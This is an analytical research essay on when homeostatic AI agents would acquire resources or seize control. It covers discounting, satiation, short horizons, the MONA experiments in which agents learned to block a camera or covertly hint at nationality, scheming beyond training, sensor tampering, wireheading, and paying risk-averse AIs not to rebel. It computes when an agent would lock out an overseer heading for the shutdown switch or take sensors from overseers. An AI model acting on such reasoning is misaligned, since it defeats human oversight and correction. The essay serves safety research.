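The value of ending outages grows in proportion to 1/r, where r is the discount rate, when outages cause a daily loss that patience can't reduce, such as the upkeep of storage. If the agent builds its storage once and the only threat is outages whose lengths are exponentially distributed, a more patient agent just builds more storage, and becoming a thousand times more patient only triples what it would give up to end the outages. Patience alone therefore doesn't create a strong motive for control, but it does when storage is burdensome, when outages can last very long, or when storage can't protect against the threat, as with permanent shutdown scored as deprivation.

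### How much would be enough

Satiation stops an agent with an endless horizon from adding to its reserve forever, even with no upkeep and no discounting. None of the factors considered so far does this. An agent that needs one unit a day for T days never needs to store more than T units, because T units would last the whole period even if every delivery stopped today.

With an endless horizon, the agent needs a stock that replaces what it uses. If stored goods earn a safe return of i per day, a stock of 1/i units produces one unit a day for ever. At 0.01 per cent a day, or about 3.7 per cent a year, that stock is 10,000 units. With the same return and a ten-year horizon, about 3,060 units are enough.

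An agent with this much has a residual deviation of zero, so another unit is worth nothing to it. This ceiling holds for any pattern of outages, including one that never ends. The ceiling is high, since 10,000 units is 27 years' supply, but it doesn't rise if the agent becomes even more patient.

Returns also lower the holding cost. With an endless horizon, a unit that earns i per day has an effective cost of C(r − i), so if i is at least r, the agent loses nothing by holding more. How much it then acquires depends on whether it can be satisfied.

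Chamberlain and Wilson (2000), in *Optimal Intertemporal Consumption under Uncertainty*, modeled a consumer who can't be satiated. The consumer has an uncertain income, earns interest on savings, and gets utility that always rises with consumption but never passes a fixed bound. If the long-run interest rate is above the discount rate, consumption eventually grows without limit, with probability one. If the two rates are equal, consumption generally settles at a finite level when income is known, but again grows without limit when income always stays unpredictable enough.

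When the interest rate equals the discount rate, the value of one more unit of wealth never rises on average under the best plan, and a theorem about such processes implies that it must converge. If it converged to a value above zero, consumption would converge to a constant level. But when income is unpredictable, constant consumption would eventually push savings either below the borrowing limit, which isn't allowed, or so high that the consumer would do better to spend more. So the value of another unit must converge to zero, which for this consumer happens only if consumption grows without limit.

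Chamberlain and Wilson admit that they have no convincing economic explanation that doesn't rely on this mathematics. Risk aversion isn't a sufficient explanation, because in their example with quadratic utility and a finite horizon, certainty equivalence holds and consumption has no tendency to rise.

Their result counts against the idea that a ceiling on utility restrains an agent. The consumer's utility is bounded, but wealth still grows forever because having more always adds some utility. For a homeostatic agent, additional units become worthless once its stock reaches a finite level. The theorems don't cover this case, since they assume that utility always rises, but the same reasoning suggests that a patient homeostatic agent saves until it is self-sufficient and then stops. In both cases consumption "converges to bliss", as the paper puts it, but for the homeostatic agent bliss is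 the set-point.

Impatient savers can have a finite wealth target without any satiation. Carroll (1992) describes households that are impatient enough to borrow against their future income if it were certain, but also prudent in Kimball's sense, which makes them reluctant to run their savings down too far. Prudence outweighs impatience when wealth is below some level, so the household saves until it reaches that level and spends any excess. Economists call these savings a buffer stock. *Theoretical Foundations of Buffer Stock Saving* (Carroll and Shanker, 2025) gives conditions on impatience that guarantee such a target exists, either for each consumer or for the population as a whole.

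An overseer who sees an agent keep a modest, steady reserve therefore can't conclude that the agent is satiable, because it may be insatiable but impatient. The two kinds of agent behave differently if interest rates rise or the agent becomes more patient, so the overseer might discover the mistake only after such a change.

### When no stock is enough

The ceiling of 1/i depends on the return being safe. Suppose instead that each day's return varies at random around 0.01 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, roughly as share prices do. The agent still draws one unit a day. If we treat time as continuous, the chance that a stock of S units eventually runs out is

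$$1-e^{-20{,}000/S}$$

With 10,000 units, which would last for ever at a safe return, the agent has an 86 per cent risk of running out, because a run of bad days early on can shrink the stock while the agent keeps drawing from it. Reducing the risk to 1 per cent takes about 2 million units. Halving it again takes about twice as many, and no stock is large enough to bring it to zero.

Theft leaves the agent with a smaller hoard but a much stronger motive for control. Suppose thieves empty the larder once every 1,000 days on average, and the agent then buys everything back at C = 1 a unit. This adds 0.001 a day to the holding cost of each unit, so the best reserve against exponential outages stays below 4.6 days' supply however patient the agent is. But the losses from theft continue forever. At r = 0.000001, an agent with a secure larder expects total losses equivalent to 20 days of deprivation,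 including the cost of the reserve. With theft, it expects about 6,610, so it would accept nearly 6,600 days of deprivation to be rid of the thieves.

When a rival wants the same supply, how much is enough for an agent depends on what the rival has. In a standard economic model of conflict, each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Suppose the loser goes without supply forever. At a discount rate of r = 0.0001, losing is equivalent to 10,000 days of deprivation. The agent's best response is to put in effort worth 900 days if the rival puts in 100, and 1,600 if the rival puts in 400. Two such agents with the same stake end up at 2,500 each, or 25,000 each at r = 0.00001. Each agent still needs only one unit a day, but the effort it devotes to getting that unit now depends on the discount rate and its rival's effort.

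### A short horizon as a safeguard

A short horizon weakens every motive described so far, so designers might try to build agents that look only a little way ahead. Joe Carlsmith's essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* lists an adequate time horizon among the prerequisites for the kind of power-seeking that could end in humans losing control. The agent must care about outcomes far enough ahead that it has time both to gain power and to use it. An AI with ten minutes to finish a coding task may not have time to hack into extra computers, even if doing so might help in principle.

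How short the horizon must be to limit power-seeking depends, as Carlsmith notes, on how quickly the AI can gain and use power. In the supply example, it depends on how much effort acquisition takes, measured as the length of deprivation that would be equally bad. An agent with horizon T will accept at most 0.01T for its first unit of reserve, and an agent that can't store anything will accept at most 0.02T to end all outages. With a ten-day horizon, these limits are 0.1 and 0.2 days of deprivation. They rule out most acquisitions for an agent that finds them laborious, but few for an agent that can make them with almost no effort.

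A short horizon also restrains the agent least when a disturbance is imminent. Suppose an agent with a ten-day horizon scores shutdown as deprivation, and an overseer is walking towards the switch. The agent would accept up to ten days of deprivation to stay on. That is far less than the 9,900 days a patient agent would accept, but it may be more than enough for the agent to lock the overseer out.

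The safeguard also prevents useful work. An agent with a 99-day horizon never buys a reserve at C = 1, so its owner can expect 73 days without supply over ten years. An agent with a ten-year horizon would buy 7.2 days' supply at the start and expect only 2 days without, for a total loss of 9.2.

Carlsmith thinks many valuable tasks don't need long horizons. Looking for hidden vulnerabilities in code, or judging whether another AI's proposed action is suspicious, can take only minutes. He sees no strong commercial argument for agents that care about an unlimited future. But helping a company grow over five years or managing someone's pension requires looking years ahead, and keeping a building or a power grid stable for decades surely does too.

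### Horizons that move

A horizon can end on a fixed date or move forward as time passes. With a fixed end date 1,000 days away, the agent starts with 4.6 days' supply in reserve and stops replacing lost stock once fewer than 100 days remain. If the horizon always extends 1,000 days from the current day, the agent never stops replacing lost stock.

A short horizon that moves forward each day still restrains the agent. The agent with a 99-day horizon refuses to pay 1 for a reserve unit today and will keep refusing at that price. But it accepts any investment that pays for itself within 99 days, and one such investment can make the next worthwhile. If it buys a tool for another purpose and the tool cuts the price of a reserve unit to 0.5, it starts to stock up. A series of such investments can lead a short-sighted agent to accumulate many resources without planning to.

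People often seem to discount hyperbolically rather than exponentially, steeply over the next few days and much less steeply over the distant future. A common formula weights a day t days ahead by 1/(1 + κt). With κ = 0.02, tomorrow counts for about 0.98 times as much as today. An exponential discounter with that factor would never buy a reserve at C = 1, but the hyperbolic discounter prefers buying one now to never having one if its horizon is longer than 320 days, because its weight on distant savings falls so slowly.

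The agent would rather buy later, though. Waiting a day lowers the weight of the price by about 0.02 and gives up only about 0.01 in protection. With an endless horizon, it most prefers to buy in 50 days, and when those days are up, it most prefers to wait another 50.

Hyperbolic discounting is weak protection against resource acquisition. An agent that foresees its own procrastination may compare buying today with never buying, and buy today. An agent that can bind itself, for instance with an order it has no right to cancel, gets its reserve on day 50. The discounting reliably restrains only agents that can neither foresee their procrastination nor bind themselves, and a capable planner can probably do both. Such a planner also has a reason to restrict its own future choices, which would make it harder for anyone else to change its course later.

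### Training an agent to be short-sighted

The most developed proposal for short-sighted training is MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025). It rewards each action only for its immediate result and for an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later, so the agent gets no credit for what actually happens afterwards. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward through a sequence of actions that its designers wouldn't want.

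"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" proves that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the overseer's approval. A homeostatic agent trained with MONA would have no reason of its own to build a reserve. It would build one if the overseer approved, so the size of the reserve would depend on the overseer's judgement. The agent would still have an incentive to influence that judgement, for example by making a pointless stockpile look sensible.

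One experiment by Farquhar and colleagues closely resembles the removal of a threat. In a small grid world called Camera Dropbox, the agent is meant to push one of two blocks into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a block going in. The agent earns 1 for each block and loses 0.01 for each step, and it can score with both blocks if it first pushes one in front of the camera. They varied how many future steps the training took into account. With a one-step horizon and accurate approval, the agent behaved as intended. With longer horizons, it learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reports a hacking rate of 0.0 per cent for the short-sighted agent with perfect approval.

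When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the job well. Even with a lot of noise, some horizon gave good performance without hacking, but in a more complicated task nobody would know in advance which horizon would work. With a horizon of several steps, rewards beyond the current horizon will also influence the agent's later actions, and those actions affect the rewards that count now. Farquhar and colleagues say this effect is hard to predict but probably more benign than ordinary long-range optimisation.

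Approval also has to come from predicting outcomes rather than observing them. In another experiment, a language-model agent rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality. A frozen model then decided on each rewritten application, and the agent's approval was based on how that decision scored. The agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its rewrites, which swayed the frozen model's decisions. It again had an incentive to influence outcomes because its approval depended on them.

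MONA has drawbacks too. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. A MONA agent would be unlikely to learn such a move, because an overseer who couldn't see the point of it wouldn't approve it. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones. MONA also doesn't prevent harm that takes only a single step.

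### From the training episode to the goal

MONA removes the incentive that training would otherwise give an agent to look far ahead, but the agent may still come to care about the distant future. Carlsmith's earlier report *Scheming AIs* (2023) defines the "incentivized episode" as the period of time that training directly pressures a model to care about. If training lasts six months, the episode can't be longer than six months, because nothing that happens later can affect the training. But a model that learns to collect gold coins within ten minutes might still acquire the goal of having as many coins as possible over all time.

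*Scheming AIs* gives arguments for and against expecting training to produce goals that extend beyond the training episode. Goals don't normally come with a time limit, and a model trained to solve a maths problem in five minutes may still want someone to solve it afterwards. A model may also measure time in steps or words rather than days, so a limit it learned in training might not correspond to any particular date. However, training penalises a longer-term goal whenever pursuing it reduces reward within the episode. Designers can look for such goals by offering the model fewer coins now in exchange for more later, and training it not to accept. This works best before the model understands that it is in training, because afterwards it may turn down the offer to protect its goal.

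Homeostatic goals seem especially likely to extend beyond the training episode, since most have no set end. An agent that learned to keep a room warm over ten-day episodes has no obvious reason to stop aiming for that on the eleventh day.

Even the length of the incentivized episode can be hard to determine. *Scheming AIs* describes a 2020 experiment by David Krueger and colleagues in which an agent chose each day between taking 1 unit of reward for itself and giving 10 to the next day's agent. Training ignored future days' rewards, so the agent should have learned to be selfish. With Q-learning, a common learning method, three of the five agents in a published plot did, but the other two learned to give the reward away almost 90 per cent of the time.

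Developers first train language models to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which seems like a very short-sighted task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) points out that these models nevertheless write long coherent texts and solve hard mathematical problems, which suggests some ability to plan ahead. This is evidence about the models' abilities, not their goals, but it means we can't rely on short-sighted training to keep a system from learning to make long plans.

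The supply example suggests when training would correct a homeostatic agent that looks too far ahead. Suppose episodes last ten days, but the agent has learned an endless horizon with r = 0.001. At C = 1, it buys 4.6 days' supply at the start of each episode and saves less than 0.2 by doing so. It loses about 4.4 per episode compared with an agent that buys nothing, so training will strongly correct this. At C = 0.01, even an agent with a ten-day horizon buys 4.6 days' supply. The far-sighted agent buys 13.8, but the extra supply lowers its reward by only about 0.07 per episode. *Scheming AIs* calls the amount of reward a model can forgo before training corrects it "slack". With even a little slack, the far-sighted agent survives training, and this is more likely the less it costs to acquire things.

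## Uncertainty about the agent's own state

The agents considered so far know exactly how far they are from their set-points, but real agents rely on sensors that make errors. Yoshida and colleagues note that living things must estimate their internal states accurately enough to regulate them, but the drive in their equations depends on the true state, with no sensing error. Uncertainty about its own state gives an agent a reason to acquire better ways of measuring it, while uncertainty about how long outages last can make it hold a larger reserve.

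### Balanced on average

Let x be the true level relative to the set-point, and let x̂ be the agent's best estimate, the average value of x given everything the agent has observed. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2] = \hat{x}^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x)$$

This follows from writing x as x̂ plus an error. The error is zero on average, so the cross term drops out.

Suppose the errors of the living-room thermometer follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 °C, and the occupant has no other information about the temperature. If it reads 22 °C, the expected squared deviation from 20 °C is 4 + 1 = 5. Opening a window until the estimate is 20 °C removes the 4 but leaves the 1, because the occupant can't correct an error without knowing its direction. A perfect thermometer would let the occupant remove the 1 as well, and this benefit is the same whether the current thermometer reads 20 °C or 22 °C.

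In the noise model, a new disturbance of variance s follows each correction, and errors carry over from one period to the next. If the agent takes one reading per period, with error variance m, the variance P that remains after each reading settles at the solution of

$$\frac{1}{P} = \frac{1}{P+s} + \frac{1}{m}$$

The first term on the right measures what the agent still knows from before, and the second what the new reading adds. With s = m = 1, P is about 0.618, so the agent expects a squared deviation of 1.618 per period. At γ = 0.99 the discounted total is 160. With a perfect sensor it would be 99, so the agent would accept a loss of up to 61 to get one. An agent with no sensor at all expects 9,900 even if it starts in perfect balance, because the disturbances pile up uncorrected. (A real room does better than that, since its deviation has a worst value.)

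### Separating estimation from control

Engineers have studied this problem most thoroughly for linear-quadratic-Gaussian control, where levels respond linearly to actions, penalties are quadratic, and disturbances and sensor errors are normally distributed. The best controller then has two parts that a designer can work out separately. An estimator computes x̂ from the readings, and a control rule acts as if x̂ were the true state. This separation principle extends certainty equivalence to agents that can't see their own state.

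Tzoumas, Carlone and colleagues (2018), in *LQG Control and Sensing Co-design*, proved that the choice of sensors separates in the same way. An agent with a limited sensor budget can first pick the sensors that minimise

$$\sum_t \mathrm{tr}\big[\Theta_t \Sigma_t\big]$$

and then work out its actions. Here Σ is the error covariance of the estimates, and Θ weights each error by how much the resulting mistake in the agent's actions matters. With a single variable, this is just a weight times the variance.

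The weights limit what an agent has reason to observe, since it has no incentive to observe states that are irrelevant to control, as Tzoumas and colleagues point out. The occupant of the house gains nothing from a thermometer in a neighbour's greenhouse, but could gain from a camera in the wood merchant's yard. In Tzoumas and colleagues' simulations of robot teams and navigation, choosing sensors for overall accuracy often worked about as badly as choosing at random, while a small set chosen using the weights did nearly as well as all the sensors together.

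Separation fails for penalties of other shapes. The occupant who minds cold nine times as much as heat aims for 21.3 °C when disturbances have a standard deviation of 1 °C. If the thermometer adds an independent error of the same size, the best target rises to 21.8 °C. A better thermometer would let this occupant burn less wood, so better sensors can partly replace a buffer.

### Paying for each reading

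In the linear-quadratic case, an agent near its setpoint needs readings as often as one far from it. Huang and Zhu (2020) showed this in *Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic-Gaussian Control with Costly Measurements*, where the agent can learn its exact state at any time for a fixed penalty O. The best schedule is periodic, and the interval depends on the penalty and the system's parameters, but not on the result of the last reading.

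The noise model shows why. After an exact reading the agent cancels its deviation, whatever it was, and the uncertainty then grows by s per period until the next reading. With readings every T periods and all periods weighted equally, the average loss is

$$\frac{s(T+1)}{2} + \frac{O}{T}$$

which is smallest near T = √(2O/s). With s = 1, the agent measures every period at a price of 0.5 and every ten periods at a price of 50.

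When a sensor can observe the state without penalty but there is a penalty for sending a reading to the agent, the sensor should send fewer readings if the agent's estimates are accurate. *Value of Information in Feedback Control* (2021) proves that it is best to send a reading only when its benefit is at least as large as the penalty, and most readings that confirm the agent's estimate don't meet this condition.

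Measuring can also disturb what the agent is trying to regulate. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects*, studied a health app that decides when to send users advice and when to survey them about their health. A survey reveals the user's state but may harm them later. They proved that measuring can still improve the best achievable result, though the later harm counts against each survey.

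### The argument from never being certain

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom argues that a paperclip maximiser may not stop even if its goal is changed to making a million paperclips and no more. He reasons that a reasonable AI "never assigns exactly zero probability" to having failed, so counting the paperclips again has a higher expected utility than halting. The AI may therefore go on building infrastructure to count them better. Bostrom allows for exceptions if the AI has a special kind of motivation system, or if its goal penalises very wide-ranging effects on the world.

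Yudkowsky and Soares restate the argument in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if an AI has even one goal it is never certain of having achieved, it will prefer that the universe's resources go towards tiny increases in its confidence. Even an AI that only wants to paint one car red could spend extra energy on making sure the car is red.

Although a homeostatic agent is never certain that it has reached its target, this uncertainty gives it a reason to acquire resources only if they can reduce the uncertainty, and only while the reduction is worth more than what the agent gives up for it. For example, if the goal is to have a million paperclips, a recount is useful because the agent can make another paperclip if one is missing. If the goal was to have them by Friday, a recount on Saturday is useless however unsure the agent is, because it can no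 longer make up a shortfall in time.

Take an agent that wants to hold a quantity at its set-point and knows nothing about the quantity's present level. Each independent reading has an error variance of 1 and costs q. After n readings the variance is 1/n, so the total loss is

$$\frac{1}{n} + qn$$

and the best n is 1/√q.

Now suppose the goal is yes-or-no, such as having a red car, and failure means a loss of 1. The chance of failure starts at one half, and each check, with any repair that follows, halves it. The k-th check therefore reduces the expected loss by 1/2^(k+1), and the agent stops checking when this reduction is less than q.

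| Cost of a check, q | Readings of a quantity | Checks on a yes-or-no goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.000001 | 1,000 | 18 |
| 0.000000000001 | 1,000,000 | 38 |
| 0 | No limit | No limit |

At q = 0.000001, the agent with the yes-or-no goal stops after 18 checks, when the chance that it has failed is about two in a million. It stops there because it would lose slightly more by making another check than it would gain.

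If checking has no drawback, the agent never has a reason to stop, and Bostrom's conclusion follows. How small the drawback must be for the agent to keep checking depends on the goal. After 100 checks on the car, the chance of failure is about 4 × 10⁻³¹, so almost any drawback would stop the agent, even a minute chance that the next check scratches the paint. After 100 readings of a quantity, another reading still reduces the expected loss by about 0.0001. The argument is therefore more robust for goals about quantities than for the red car in Yudkowsky and Soares's example.

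Checking can use a lot of resources even when the agent loses little per check. The first agent in the table accepts a total loss of only 0.001 for a thousand readings, compared with 0.1 for ten readings when the loss per reading is higher. But if each reading ties up the same amount of equipment, the thousand readings use a hundred times as much as the ten. As with other acquisitions, the loss includes only what the agent gives up, so equipment that it can seize without trouble adds almost nothing to the loss. *It’s Hard to Get Robust Laziness*, another part of the supplement, makes the related point that someone who becomes smarter and better resourced can get more done with the same effort.

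When the unknown quantity never changes, a patient agent has reason to take more readings, because it can use the same estimate in every future period. With γ = 0.99 and q = 0.01, the best number of readings rises from 10 to about 100. If disturbances keep changing the quantity, old readings go out of date and the agent has to keep taking new ones. With s = 1 and the same q, an agent in the noise model takes about nine readings per period and has no reason to increase that number over time.

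### Biased sensors

Taking more readings reduces only the errors that differ from one reading to the next. Suppose a thermometer also has a constant bias of unknown size, to which the agent assigns a variance of 0.25. After n readings, the remaining variance is 0.25 + 1/n. With a penalty of q = 0.000001 per reading, the agent takes 1,000 readings, which leaves a variance of 0.251. Another thousand would reduce the variance by 0.0005 but add 0.001 in penalties. Adding a second thermometer of a different make, with an independent bias of the same variance, would reduce the variance by about 0.125.

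So an agent aware of possible bias wants different instruments rather than more readings from the old one. This partly restores Bostrom's argument. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the agent's method of counting paperclips is wrong, recounting by the same method can't reduce that chance. The agent would accept a loss of up to 0.001 for an independent method, a thousand times what it would accept for a recount at q = 0.000001. A very capable agent could keep thinking of stranger ways to be wrong, each needing its own equipment to rule out, but the value of ruling out each one is proportional to its probability.

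An agent that doesn't suspect its sensor is biased will regulate toward the wrong state. If the thermometer reads 2 °C low, the occupant heats the room to 22 °C instead of 20 °C and is satisfied, although the squared deviation is 4. More readings only make the occupant more confident of the wrong temperature. The theorem of Tzoumas and colleagues doesn't cover this case because it assumes that sensor errors average zero.

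The problem is much worse if no action can bring the reading to the set-point. If the dial is stuck at 17 °C, the occupant keeps adding logs when the room is already far too hot. In the supply example, suppose the agent's gauge never registers deliveries. The agent believes it goes without supply every day, and at r = 0.0001 it expects 10,000 days of deprivation instead of 200. It would give up fifty times as much as a well-informed agent for a complete remedy, and nothing it received would satisfy it.

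A capable planner should notice when its dial is stuck. Suppose it starts out believing there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the dial is stuck. Each time it adds heat and the dial doesn't move, that result is ten times as likely if the dial is stuck as if it works. After three such attempts, the dial is about as likely to be stuck as working, and after six, the odds are about a thousand to one that it is stuck. The planner then has a reason to repair the dial instead of heating the room. An agent will act deprived forever only if it rules out a fault from the start or has an objective that depends on the reading itself.

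### Sensors that someone may have altered

Tampering creates a different kind of uncertainty, because a person who alters a sensor can choose what it shows. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that someone has set the thermometer to show 20 °C in a room that is ten degrees off and will stay that way unless the agent finds out. This possibility alone adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 to the expected squared deviation per period, or 99 in total at γ = 0.99. More readings don't help, because the altered thermometer shows the same temperature as a working one in a room at 20 °C.

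The agent would benefit from resources that give it control over its measuring equipment. It could lock the thermometer's case, install an instrument that nobody else can reach, or keep other people out of the room. If each safeguard halves the remaining risk and causes a loss of 1, the agent adds six and stops, as it did with insulation. Each safeguard may depend on a lock or camera that someone could tamper with, but the agent stops adding layers of protection when another would cause more loss than it is expected to prevent.

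A sensor that reports only important changes is especially problematic here because the agent receives no signal both when all is well and when someone has cut the wire. The agent needs either control over the wire or regular test messages, which bring back some of the communication that the sensor was meant to avoid.

Overseers who recalibrate drifting sensors are useful to the agent, but they are also best placed to deceive it. They might have a good reason to do so, since an agent that believes false readings of perfect balance has less reason to act. If the agent's objective depends on the true temperature and it suspects deception, it has a motive to take control of the sensors from the overseers.

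The opposite problem arises if the objective depends on the reading. *Interoceptive machine framework* makes estimates of the agent's internal state a primary reward signal. An agent rewarded for an estimate of 20 °C could earn the reward by fixing the dial at 20 °C and letting the room freeze, which researchers call wireheading. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter, explains that an AI with enough access to its own internal state can manipulate that state more easily than an animal can.

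Wireheading doesn't guarantee satiation either, because somebody may repair the sensor. In the noise model with s = 1 and γ = 0.99, if an engineer has a 1 per cent chance per period of repairing the dial for good, the agent expects to lose about 50 and would accept a loss of up to that amount to keep the engineer away. An agent that cares about the true temperature would also gain from being the only one who can touch the dial, although it wants the dial to be accurate rather than to stay at 20 °C.

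### A tolerance band around the set-point

Designers can reduce the agent's demand for measurement by penalising deviations only outside a band. For example, the penalty could be zero within 2 °C of the set-point and equal to the square of any excess beyond that.

| | Exact set-point | Band of ±2 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Best number of readings at q = 0.01 | 10 | 2 |
| Best number of readings at q = 0.000001 | 1,000 | 5 |
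| Loss per period if the thermometer reads 2 °C low, ignoring noise | 4 | 0 |
| Total loss from a 1 per cent chance of a hidden ten-degree deviation | 99 | 63 |

The band protects the agent well against random error, because after a few readings an estimate in the middle of the band is almost never wrong by more than 2 °C. The value of a sensor now depends on where in the band the agent is. With an error variance of 1, the expected penalty is about 0.01 in the middle and 0.5 at the edge. An agent that saves effort by letting the temperature drift to the edge therefore benefits much more from a good thermometer than one that stays in the middle.

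A band of acceptable values helps against sensor bias only if the bias is small enough to fit within the band. An agent that accepts 18 to 22 °C can tolerate a thermometer that reads one degree low, but if the thermometer is stuck at 17 °C, the agent will always believe it is too cold.

For yes-or-no goals, the effect of tolerance depends on what the agent tolerates. If it accepts anything from 95 to 105 paperclips, and this cuts the initial chance of failure from one half to one in a thousand, it makes nine checks at q = 0.000001 instead of 18. If checks were free, it would still have no reason to stop. A reader of *Superintelligence 12* suggested letting the AI tolerate doubt by counting 89 to 95 per cent certainty as enough. An agent that treats any failure chance below 5 per cent as no loss gains nothing after its fourth check, even if checks are free. With free checks, it also loses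 nothing by continuing. According to a reply in the same discussion, Bostrom considered similar limits at length and still thought the AI would be extremely difficult to constrain.

The band is least effective against tampering, because the hidden deviation can be far larger than any ordinary sensor error. It lowers the total loss by only about a third, so the agent keeps most of its motive to control the thermometer. Removing that motive completely would require a band so wide that the agent accepted a living room at 10 °C.

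## Risk, effort and delegation as limits on acquisition

An agent that could lock out its overseers almost without effort may still leave them alone, because the attempt might fail. Suppose a homeostatic agent has one chance to seize control of everything that interrupts its supply. Success removes all deviation forever. Failure leaves the agent with no supply forever, at a loss of 1 a day. If p is the probability of success, the attempt has an expected loss of 1 − p a day, while leaving things as they are means a loss of V a day, the agent's residual deviation. Seizing control therefore pays only if

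$$p > 1 - V$$

In the supply example, V is 0.0066 a day with the best reserve at k = 0.001, so the agent has to be more than 99.34 per cent sure of success. Without a reserve, V is 0.02 a day and the agent has to be more than 98 per cent sure. The discount rate does not affect these thresholds, because a patient agent values the end of all outages more than an impatient one does but also loses more from permanent failure, in the same proportion.

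A maximiser whose value is proportional to the resources it controls might hold 1 per cent of everything and lose that if it tried to seize the rest and failed. It gains on average from trying whenever its chance of success is above 1 per cent. Diminishing returns deter it somewhat, since the threshold rises to 10 per cent if value grows with the square root of resources.

In each case, the threshold measures the agent's present position on a scale from the worst outcome to the best. A well-supplied homeostatic agent is more than 99 per cent of the way up this scale, so it could lose far more than it could gain. Satiation restrains an agent mainly by limiting the possible gain.

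The same arithmetic makes a deprived homeostatic agent dangerous. With a V of 0.9, it needs only a 10 per cent chance of success. An agent whose gauge never registers deliveries believes its V is 1, so it sees nothing to lose and will accept any chance of success.

### What lowers the threshold

The figure of 99.34 per cent assumes a very harsh penalty for failure. Suppose that failure instead means M days without supply, after which the agent returns to its old situation. Seizing control then pays if

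$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{(1-V)\,(1-e^{-rM})}{V}$$

The table gives the success probability the agent needs at r = 0.0001. The last column is for an agent that has bought guaranteed delivery for 0.001 a day.

| Time without supply after failure | No reserve (V = 0.02) | Best reserve (V = 0.0066) | Guaranteed delivery (V = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | 13% | 50% |
| 100 days | 33% | 60% | 91% |
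| 1 year | 64% | 84% | 97% |
| For ever | 98% | 99.34% | 99.9% |

A more secure supply raises the threshold in every row and matters most when the penalty is mild. Guaranteeing an agent's deliveries adds far more safety when overseers can only suspend it for ten days than when they can cut it off permanently.

Patience matters again if the penalty is temporary, because the benefits of success would last much longer than the penalty for failure. At r = 0.00001, the threat of a hundred days without supply deters the agent with a reserve only if its chance of success is below 13 per cent, rather than 60 per cent.

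The agent's incentives also depend on who holds its supply. If it has a hidden stock that would support it indefinitely, its overseers can't deprive it of anything, so any chance of removing a remaining nuisance is worth taking. A guaranteed delivery may give the agent the same V, but it also gives the agent a reason to avoid that risk, because the overseers could stop the delivery.

Growing capability raises p, bringing the agent closer to the threshold. Suppose an agent starts with an even chance of success and each improvement halves its chance of failure. Without a reserve, it crosses the threshold for permanent deprivation after five improvements. With the best reserve at k = 0.001, it does so after seven. If the improvements also make storage ten times easier, V falls to 0.0011 and the agent crosses after nine. Better storage therefore delays the attempt, but not for long if p keeps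 rising. The decision also depends on the agent's own estimate of p, so an overconfident agent may try much sooner and fail.

None of this restrains an agent that can gain control without risk. If it can buy the road, then the snowplough, and then the firm that employs the council's engineers, all without endangering its supply, the probability threshold never applies and only the price of each purchase can limit it.

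### Paying AIs not to rebel

Designers can try to create the same reluctance in agents that have no set-points. Shulman (2010), in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, argued that the likelihood of AI aggression depends on how much the AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with aggression. An AI that could plausibly but not confidently threaten humanity would then have less motive for conflict than a very powerful one. Salamon and Shulman, in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, imagined a young artificial general intelligence, confined to a box, that estimates its chance of escaping at 80 per cent. If it valued resources linearly, it would try to escape unless its keepers offered it more than 80 per cent of what it could win outside, whereas a risk-averse machine might stay for much less.

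Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) develops this into a proposal for AI companies. They would train their AIs to value resources with sharply diminishing returns, and then pay them for their work. If an AI turned out to have goals its developers never intended, such as making paperclips, it could spend its wages on those goals and would forfeit them by rebelling. The recommended utility function over wealth w, in dollars, is

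$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

where α sets the degree of risk aversion. Suppose α is 0.01, the AI thinks a rebellion has an even chance of winning it the universe, and it thinks its developers have only a 51 per cent chance of honouring an offer. An offer of about $394 is enough, because it gives the AI 98 per cent of all the utility it could ever gain, and 51 per cent of 98 per cent is about 50 per cent. If the AI discounts future payments at 10 per cent a year, $394 corresponds to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

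More generally, if q is the AI's credence that it will get paid and p its chance of a successful rebellion, the necessary offer is

$$x = \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}$$

With q at 90 per cent and p at 50, the offer falls to $81. If p is at least as high as q, no offer is large enough.

An AI like this is only partly like a homeostatic agent. At $394 it is about 2 per cent short of its ceiling, just as the supply agent without a reserve is short of perfect balance, but it has no set-point. Because α is constant, its attitude to a gamble doesn't depend on how rich it already is, and the next few hundred dollars always matter far more to it than anything beyond them. A wage therefore continues to motivate it, whereas a homeostatic agent that has already stored all it can use has no reason to work for another delivery.

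Forethought argues that the target range for α is broad. With α ten thousand times smaller, the offer in the example rises to $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day, which might still be a bargain for a day of superintelligent labour. But an AI can also be too risk-averse. With α above about 0.07, it would rather steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of getting away with it than accept a 51 per cent chance of $394. An AI that is extremely cautious about large gambles therefore tends to favour small, safe thefts, and a homeostatic agent close to its set-point has the same weakness.

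The proposal has several limits that Forethought acknowledges:

- An extremely powerful AI may be surer of winning than of getting paid. The hope is to make deals with weaker AIs first and use their work to align the stronger ones.
- A risk-averse AI may refuse instructions that raise the risk of something it regards as a catastrophe. It will tolerate a doubling of that risk if it has a 50 per cent chance of receiving and spending its pay even when catastrophe strikes, and a tenfold increase if that chance is 90 per cent. For this reason *Risk-Averse AIs* advises against giving such an AI the unconstrained goal of maximising welfare.
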